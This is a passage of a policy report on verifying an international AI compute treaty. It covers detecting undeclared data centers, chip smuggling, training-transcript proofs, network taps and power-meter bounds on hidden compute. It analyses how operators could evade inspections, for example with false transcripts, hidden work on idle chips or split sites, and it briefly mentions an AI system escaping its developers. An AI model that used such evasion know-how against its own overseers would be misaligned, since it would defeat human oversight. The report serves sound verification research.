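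Secrecy is only one way to break an agreement. Allison and Herzog describe three ways countries have pursued nuclear weapons: hiding the work, hedging by legally building up the ability to make weapons later, and sprinting openly for a bomb. A country in an AI pause could hedge by buying chips, declaring all of them, and then expelling the inspectors. Other countries would know immediately, so only the speed and strength of their response would matter. Better detection could even lead a country to sprint if it feared that its secret project would be discovered. Allison and Herzog also expect methods of evasion to improve steadily while inspection agencies improve in bursts, usually after a crisis. A successful secret project could show other countries that the inspectors had fallen behind and encourage them to try as well.

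### When transparency threatens security

Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, but inspections can also expose a country's secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy. The access a country needs to check its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. A country may therefore refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat.

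Inspections risk exposing the most secrets when forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other structures, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one may learn commercial secrets. AI data centers fall in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, train new models and analyse intelligence. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected and how busy they are, and the answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

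The harm from exposing secrets during inspections could determine whether an agreement is possible. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the first day. Exposing secrets would have the same effect if it hurt each country as much as paying for the inspections, and if both burdens grew with the amount of monitoring.

Harack and colleagues call this conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff" and are fairly optimistic about solving it for data centers. They think a few years of serious work could produce verification hardware that confirms compliance without revealing what a country is computing. The War on the Rocks article, however, calls it "conjecture" whether such a system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Its proposed standard is that the inspected country can check which data the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

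Better analysis makes it easier to detect violations, but also to work out secrets from harmless-looking data. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal when a company runs its experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A country also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from records that inspectors store today. If it responds by sharing less, its rival will be less sure that it is complying, and the treaty's opponents in the rival country can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections.

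How much doubt to accept is a political decision as well as a technical one. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they also created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

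### Monitoring as an early warning

Countries that cannot agree to stop AI development might still agree to tell each other about large training runs. The War on the Rocks article considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and allow monitoring of it. Neither country would have to limit its development, but each would have less reason to fear that the other was about to surprise it with a much stronger system.

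A warning agreement requires less of both sides than a pause, and it would provide reassurance, which is the main purpose of nuclear safeguards. According to another IAEA booklet, distrust can itself give a country a motive to consider nuclear weapons, and independent checks help to dispel that distrust. Likewise, a government that knew its rival was not running a giant secret project could cancel its own expensive emergency programme.

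But both countries will want warning of each other's progress only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country believed that a few months' advantage would bring lasting dominance, it would lose by revealing its progress, though its rival would still welcome the information. The article assumes, without trying to prove it, that the two countries share an interest in avoiding surprises.

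Declarations could also reveal to two rivals that they are close, and the race models described earlier suggest that this knowledge can be dangerous. Keeping progress confidential could avoid this, but a warning agreement allows less confidentiality than a pause because its purpose is to tell each side what the other is about to build.

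## Finding AI data centers that nobody declared

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret project within a year was enough to deter a government from starting one. That chance is an input to the game. Real inspectors would have to find an undeclared site, and their odds depend mainly on the site's size and how hard the owner has tried to hide it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Inspectors can look for missing chips, for the building that houses them, or for people who know about either. The methods that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed differ in what they can reveal and in whose help they require:

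| Evidence | What it can reveal | Whose help inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Chipmakers and sellers |
| Satellite images | Buildings and their cooling equipment | Nobody's |
| Aerial photographs | The same in finer detail, and from the side | The country that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | The electricity company |
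| Intercepted communications | Unusual data traffic | An intelligence agency |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Somebody with access to land nearby |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Location, purpose and the people involved | Insiders willing to talk |

Records are the natural place to start because so few firms make AI chips. If factories had shipped 20 million H100-equivalents and countries had declared 19 million, inspectors would know to look for the other 1 million before examining any buildings. But sales records rarely give an address, and they become less reliable each time somebody resells the chips.

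Satellites can find data centers because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, although it can fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

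Electricity records can also help reveal a site. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's consumption hardly changes. However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so inspectors can use high consumption to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a site is an AI data center. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, about as much as 75,000 H100-equivalents would use.

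Monitoring communications is less helpful, because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment even when a site is underground, but they work only at close range, so inspectors would use them to check a suspected site rather than to search a whole country.

People who know about a secret data center can reveal it even if it looks ordinary. Suppose 500 people know about one, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 10%. These numbers are made up, and the real chance of a report would be much lower in a country that punishes informers harshly. But they show why a small site is harder to find through people as well as through satellites.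 Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, which could make each person more likely to come forward.

### How small a site inspectors can find

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions with the size of the training run that each site could complete in 180 days, on the same assumptions as before:

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Training in 180 days | If nobody is hiding the site | If somebody is hiding it |
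|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

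Detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges count only known data centers and probably leave out many in China.

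The limit of about 10 megawatts for detecting data centers by satellite is based on one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show that satellites are useless below 10 megawatts. A method that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. A perfect score on large sites can also mislead, because a method that missed one in ten would still find 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

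The figure also applies only to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. A government with money and time can weaken or disguise many of the signals that inspectors look for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They call the effect of active concealment very uncertain and do not say how likely such a site would be to escape detection, so the chance could be one in a hundred or one in two.

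These gaps in detection matter more for treaties that set lower compute limits. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days takes 81,000 H100s, which is near the top of the range that inspectors can't rule out. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes 81, which would fit in a building that no method in the table of evidence could reliably find. The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose requires monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. A treaty with such a low limit has to depend on tracking chips from the factory and on whistleblowers.

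More efficient chips also make detection harder, because satellites and electricity records can indicate how much power a site uses but not how fast it computes. Colossus 2, a giant site in Memphis, uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would have nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, rather than about 10,000.

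### When several methods look for the same site

Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site. If they are independent, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that all three miss the site is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Real methods can share weaknesses. Imagine that 30% of hidden sites have a feature that defeats all three. For each method still to detect half of all sites, it must detect 0.5 / 0.7 = 71% of the rest and miss about 29% of them. The share of sites that escape is then:

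0.30 + 0.70 × 0.286³ ≈ 32%

A fourth method with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 30%, while one that detected half of all sites, with or without the troublesome feature, would reduce it to 16%. An inspectorate that already has several kinds of camera might therefore gain more from a whistleblower programme than from another camera.

Satellite images and electricity records are only partly independent ways to find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent because a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. But both methods depend on how much electricity the site uses, so both work less well on smaller sites.

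Inspectors also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose 20,000 buildings could house a small data center, and ten of them secretly do. A test that flags 90% of the secret sites and 2% of the ordinary buildings would produce nine correct flags and about 400 wrong ones. A second independent test with the same error rates gives inspectors a choice:

| Which buildings inspectors visit | Secret sites found | Visits |
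|---|---|---|
| All that the first test flags | 9 | About 409 |
| Only those that both tests flag | About 8 | About 16 |
| All that either test flags | Nearly 10 | About 800 |

The calculation for three methods that each detect 50% assumes that inspectors follow up every flag, as in the last row. If a treaty allowed only 20 surprise visits a year, inspectors would be closer to the middle row and would miss more sites. The number of visits can limit detection as much as the quality of the sensors. Governments may also fail to agree on that number, as they did in the test-ban talks of 1963.

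### Chips that have already gone astray

Chip smuggling can make official sales records badly inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

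Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged had been diverted from legitimate supply chains, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of such diversion becomes public. The result was about 530,000.

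The second method multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and gave more weight to the first. The estimates' rough agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on some of the same reports.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

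Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent most of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists allege this gap of about 50,000 chips, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

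Officials have confirmed less than that, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents checked the company's premises with Singaporean law enforcement. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through it to Malaysia, and Malaysia is examining whether anyone sent chips on to other countries. None of the three governments says in its statements that the chips reached China.

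Investigators in the Megaspeed case used much the same tools as a treaty inspectorate would, including the manufacturer's records and visits to the company, and they had help from Singapore. Roughly two years after the investigation opened, officials still had not said publicly where the chips were. In Gan's example, a secret project would need only 12 months to overtake a leader that had paused.

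The Chinese government may, however, know about smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to conceal them from the government, which could declare them under a treaty. The chips are also scattered among many buyers. The 660,000 figure therefore measures how much computing power can escape one country's export controls, but it is a poor guide to the size of any single secret project.

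### What a hidden project could achieve

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how far a secret project would get. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can audit. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

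About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

A single secret project would probably get only part of the remainder. According to the scenario's estimate, a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the deal competently. In the branch of the story where China tries this, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25%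 of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

A project of that size could still complete a training run of about 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days, six times the highest limit in the treaty proposals described earlier. In the scenario, it would probably fall behind anyway, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as training runs. Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

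One reader of the scenario worked out that the secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the pause begins. The same reader asked how this could take so long when an open race would cover the same ground in about a year. A simple rule gives a similar answer. Suppose the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. Then the time the hidden project needs is:

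T = T₀ × √(C / (a × c))

Here T₀ is the time that open developers would need, C is their research computing power, c is the hidden project's, and a is how many times more productive leaked methods make each hidden chip. With T₀ at one year, C at 100 million, c at 500,000 and no leaks (a = 1), T is √200, or about 14 years. The rule is much cruder than the scenario's own analysis, but it shows how sensitive the result is:

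| Hidden H100-equivalents | No leaked methods | Leaks make each chip 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the scenario's project) | 14 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 million (the authors' median before allowing for detection) | 8 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.8 million (1.4% of 200 million) | 6 years | 1.9 years |

The 14-year figure also depends on the assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. It would be about six years if research speed grew with the cube root, and 200 if it grew in direct proportion.

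Leaks are a particular problem for Plan A because it requires developers to publish nearly all of their research so that outsiders can check how safe it is. People running secret projects could read it too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company discovers a way for AI systems to keep learning after training. The scenario concedes that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American and Chinese leaders agree to ban such work, but the early results are already public.

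To limit the problem, the scenario has declared developers improve their systems mainly with more chips, which a secret project can't copy, and restricts new algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic doubts that this would be enough and expects researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that even modest hardware becomes dangerous. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case most leaked methods would do less for a small project.

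The benefit of a secret project falling behind depends on the danger. If the fear is military dominance, the project's strength relative to everyone else's matters, so declared AI systems that keep improving offer some protection. Under a complete halt, such as the one MIRI proposes, the same hidden chips would bring a larger military advantage because nobody else's AI would be improving. If the fear is loss of control, the project only has to reach a fixed level of capability. A system that could escape its developers in 2031 could also do so in 2044, unless the rest of the world had used the extra years to prepare.

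The scenario gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the deal and cheat even if the secret project was unlikely to win.

Whether a government would be tempted by a secret project with a low chance of success depends on why the chance is low. A project with a 40% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of being fast enough succeeds 8% of the time, but inspectors catch it 60% of the time. A project with a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 9% chance of being fast enough is about as likely to succeed, but inspectors catch it only 10% of the time. If the second project failed, the government would usually lose little more than the cost of the project.

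The authors think inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and they expect better lie detectors and verification technology to remove almost all doubt by 2040. A single site of that size would be five times the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't rule out, but if the project were split across several smaller sites, each could fall within that range.

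Plan A allows for inspectors never finding the hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that these chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It argues that the two countries should therefore get what they want from the deal before then. If leaked methods cut the decade to three years, researchers would have only that long to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

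## Checking what declared chips are doing

According to the estimate behind Plan A, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centers that countries could declare. An inspector there can count the chips, check their serial numbers and read the electricity meter, yet still not know what the chips are computing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that a beneficial training run and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, whereas they can't tell a model's purpose just by looking at the billions of numbers that make up its weights.

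Training a model and running one are also hard to tell apart from outside, since both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of this training consists of running the model, so the difference in internet traffic mentioned earlier is less useful for detecting it. Chips that could only run models would avoid the problem, but today's AI chips can also train them, and some do unrelated work such as climate modelling.

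Software can often identify what a chip is doing from readings such as power and memory use if the operator cooperates. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the software becomes less accurate when an operator disguises the work. Many of the readings also come from the chip itself, which the operator controls.

### How a developer could prove what it trained

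Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check past training runs without seeing a developer's secrets. It has four steps:

1. **Chips record snapshots.** At random times, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. Inspectors can later obtain its hash, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the copy but doesn't reveal the weights. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average.
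2. **The developer supplies a training transcript.** This is a record of the training data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. At first, inspectors receive only hashes of it.
3. **Inspectors re-run sampled parts.** They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and see whether they arrive at roughly the next checkpoint. They do this on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
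4. **Inspectors examine a random sample of chips.** They check each chip's serial number, compare its stored hashes with the transcripts, and look for signs of tampering.

The scheme also needs a complete register of chips, so that none are missing from the sample.

A model's weights at any moment depend almost entirely on the data and settings that produced them. A developer that trained a forbidden model would therefore have to explain each snapshot of the weights that inspectors found. If it gave them a true transcript of the training, they could find the violation by adding up the compute used, searching the data for forbidden material, or testing the finished model for dangerous abilities. To hide the violation, the developer would need a false transcript that still reproduced the snapshots in the inspectors' re-run.

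The re-run is the least certain step. Repeating all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, and small differences between chips mean that even a re-run of honestly reported training matches the original only approximately. When Shavit wrote, researchers had defeated an earlier version of this test, and nobody had proved that any version would catch every false transcript, which Shavit left as an open problem.

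Inspectors have some advantages. The developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which parts they will re-run, and they can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. They could also require the developer to register its data and settings before training starts, but registering data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data as it trains.

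A second gap is that some chips would go unmonitored. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing an exempt job, so some chips would have to go without the snapshot software for now. The scheme could then show only that no violation took place on the chips the developer let inspectors monitor.

### How many chips inspectors have to check

If an operator misuses k of its N chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they check at least one misused chip is:

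P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If the operator misuses 1% of its chips, the probability that 300 checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works about as well for a fleet of a million chips as for one of 10,000. But 1% of a million H100s is 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days on the earlier assumptions. Inspectors of large fleets therefore have to detect much smaller shares, and detecting a share ten times smaller takes about ten times as many checks.

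The table applies the formula to the limits on training runs discussed earlier. It assumes that inspectors have a register of all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and that each counts as one chip. The last column uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 180 days | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Inspectors needed |
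|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 81,000 | 750 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,100 | 7,500 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 810 | 75,000 | 150 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 81 | 750,000 | 1,500 |

Shavit reached a similar result with different assumptions. Detecting a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. A small agency could enforce the higher compute limits, but enforcing the lowest would take several times as many inspectors as the IAEA had.

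These numbers hold only if every check of a misused chip exposes the misuse. If each check had only a 50% chance of doing so, the 300 checks in the first example would catch the misuse 78% of the time instead of 95%. Extra checks can make up for that weakness, but no number of checks would expose a type of false transcript that passed every test.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If one in a thousand compliant chips failed its check because of a technical fault, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and 7,500 checks would almost certainly raise one. Inspectors would need an agreed way to investigate failures before anyone treated one as a violation.

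### Six layers of verification

Shavit's scheme depends on security features inside the AI chips. Baker and colleagues describe that approach as one of six layers, meaning six largely separate ways to verify the same agreement:

| Layer | What it checks | Hardware that inspectors must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own signed records of their work | The AI chips themselves | Needs much more secure chips |
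| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The taps and a small cluster for analysis | Needs development and testing |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use and similar measurements fit the declared work | The sensors and a small cluster for re-runs | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | None | Could start soon |
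| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts are consistent | None | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any sign of a violation that an agency can find | None shared with the other side | Already in use for other treaties |

The first layer gives the clearest view of a chip's work, because the other two technical layers have to infer it from outside. But current chips probably aren't secure enough for their records to be trusted if a determined government tries to falsify them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chips' security features may still be useful between parties that trust each other more. The UK AI Security Institute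 has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because technicians could add them to existing data centers, and both sides could examine the devices beforehand. Whistleblowing and interviews are the only layers ready now, since they need no new technology, but their chance of detection is the hardest to estimate.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully, so using several would provide a lot of redundancy. But the layers are less independent than this suggests. Network taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the results, and a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

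An operator that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false training transcript 95% of the time but undeclared work on a declared chip only 30% of the time, a rational cheat would choose the undeclared work, and the higher detection rate for transcripts would make little difference. So a developer's proof of what it trained has to come with evidence that its chips did nothing else.

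### Verification between rivals

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, Cankaya tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. The draft assumes that each government may try to cheat and may use the inspections to steal the other's secrets. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. AI chips are far more complex, which leaves little hope of making them trustworthy to both sides.

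Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from judging it. Network taps would record everything entering and leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred chips and send inspectors only hashes of the data. The operator would store the data. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data center.

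At least three separate computers would then repeat the recorded work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The system would release a result only if they agreed. Each side could also use fast commercial chips it didn't trust. It would hide the expected answer from these chips, so they would have to do the calculation to get it right, and a much simpler trusted device would compare their answer with the operator's claim. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibres that split a light signal so that each side sees the same message.

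Checking what declared chips are doing would allow more detailed rules than a limit on training compute. Inspectors could check whether a model was on an approved list or whether somebody had used it for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya thinks inspectors couldn't enforce such rules if they knew only the total compute or how it was split between training and inference.

In the draft, Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. A cryptographic method is used on a sample of the answers to prove that they came from the declared model, without revealing the model. With 100 chips producing these proofs, a day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That limit would still allow almost 5 million forbidden requests a day. The estimate uses the computation measured for proofs on a model with 13 billion parameters,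 and each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as much.

Cankaya wants a system that technicians could install in weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system yet. The missing parts include a secure device that removes hidden messages from network traffic and shielding that factories could mass-produce. Training would be harder to monitor than inference, because training chips exchange so much data that inspectors would need faster taps or a boundary around the entire training cluster. The draft is one researcher's proposal, and Cankaya published it partly to find out what is wrong with it.

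### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so an electricity meter ought to limit how much computing an operator can hide. The meter sits outside the chip, where the operator can't alter its readings. Kimpson and colleagues tested how tight that limit is by measuring Nvidia A100s, released in 2020.

It is difficult to infer how much work a chip has done from its electricity use, because operations use different amounts of energy. Measured energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on how precise the numbers were. The same amount of electricity could therefore power one operation or about 25. Even when inspectors knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. Inspectors have to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, which limits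 what they can check.

This gap is the largest amount of hidden work that the readings can't rule out, as a percentage of all the work the machine could have done in the same time using the declared number format. In the worst case it is 116%. It can exceed 100% because chips handle some simpler number formats up to twice as fast.

This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that declared work, hidden work and background power are all as favorable as possible to a cheating operator at the same time, which may be impossible. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity, so the true limit for these chips lies between 41% and 116%.

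The bound falls as inspectors learn more or assume more. The last column shows what the same percentage would mean at a site with 100,000 chips:

| What inspectors know or assume, added row by row | Hidden work they can't exclude | Equivalent at a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 116,000 chips |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% | 34,000 chips |
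| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% | 7,100 chips |
| The chips' background power is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 5.9% | 5,900 chips |

Re-running the declared work helps a lot only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the chips originally ran, because clock speed affects how much energy each operation uses. No method for observing clock speed is ready for use against an uncooperative operator. If inspectors don't know it, the bound after a re-run is still about 100%. The 34% bound also assumes that the inspectors' hardware closely matches the operator's. With chips from a different manufacturer, it might be 54%.

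The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding and the state of its chips. These assumptions are reasonable if inspectors fear a project that resembles the measured workloads, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that 5.9% is not a general limit on useful hidden work. Inspectors worried about a secret training run might instead assume that it uses 16-bit numbers, as large training runs usually do. The bound is then 66% without re-runs and 23% with them.

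The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the chips' capacity, which is realistic because it is close to the 40% in the training examples above. Filling the chips with verified work would leave less room for hidden work. If verified work used 95% of capacity, no more than 10% could be hidden, whatever the meter showed, but real training rarely comes near 95%.

Nobody has calculated the bound for newer chips or for a whole data center. The researchers also used the A100's internal energy counter as a stand-in for an external meter. An external meter would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in electrical conversion, making its readings harder to interpret.

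### Declared, verified and switched off

These results mean that a country could declare every chip it owns and still leave much of its computing unverified. Even if the 5.9% bound held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the unverified computing would equal that of 5,900 chips, enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days. That is below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but seven times a limit of 10²⁵. A treaty with the lower limit would need evidence from other sources, such as network taps, to verify the rest.

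Chips that are supposed to be idle pose the same problem. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in the tests, depending on its state. By the researchers' formula, a chip drawing this much power could be doing hidden work equal to as much as about 26% of its capacity, or about 5% if each hidden operation uses as much energy as one in the measured AI workloads. The rival described earlier has a million chips and lets inspectors see 900,000 of them idle. If the 5% figure held for those 900,000, they could do hidden work equal to the full capacity of about 47,000 chips while appearing idle on a power meter.

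Cutting the power removes this uncertainty, because a chip without electricity can't compute. Inspectors would have less to infer than with any other check on declared chips. They wouldn't need to know the chips' clock speed, number format or software. They would only have to confirm that the chips were still there and had no other source of power, and they could do this with seals, cameras and repeated visits.

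Switching chips off is also the most expensive check, because the owner loses the permitted work along with the forbidden work. A million idle H100s, at $30,000 each and with an assumed working life of five years, would waste about $6 billion of hardware a year, not counting the value of what they could have produced. A treaty could reduce the cost by requiring a shutdown only of chips whose work inspectors can't verify, but with today's methods that might be most of them.

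The protection also lasts only while the chips are off. If the rival expelled the inspectors and restarted its 900,000 chips, it could complete the 90-day training run described earlier in about ten days.

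## How long a limit on computing power keeps working

A limit on training runs protects people only while a dangerous system needs more compute than the limit allows. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute, and chipmakers keep fitting more computing power into smaller spaces. A cluster that was too small to train a dangerous system when governments signed a treaty could be large enough a few years later. Monitoring that at first covered every cluster capable of training such a system would then miss some, even if nobody had hidden chips or lied to inspectors.

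How long a limit on computing power keeps working depends mainly on how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. Despite the name, some of the improvement comes from better training data.

### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reached it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Their study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step, which have recently brought large gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

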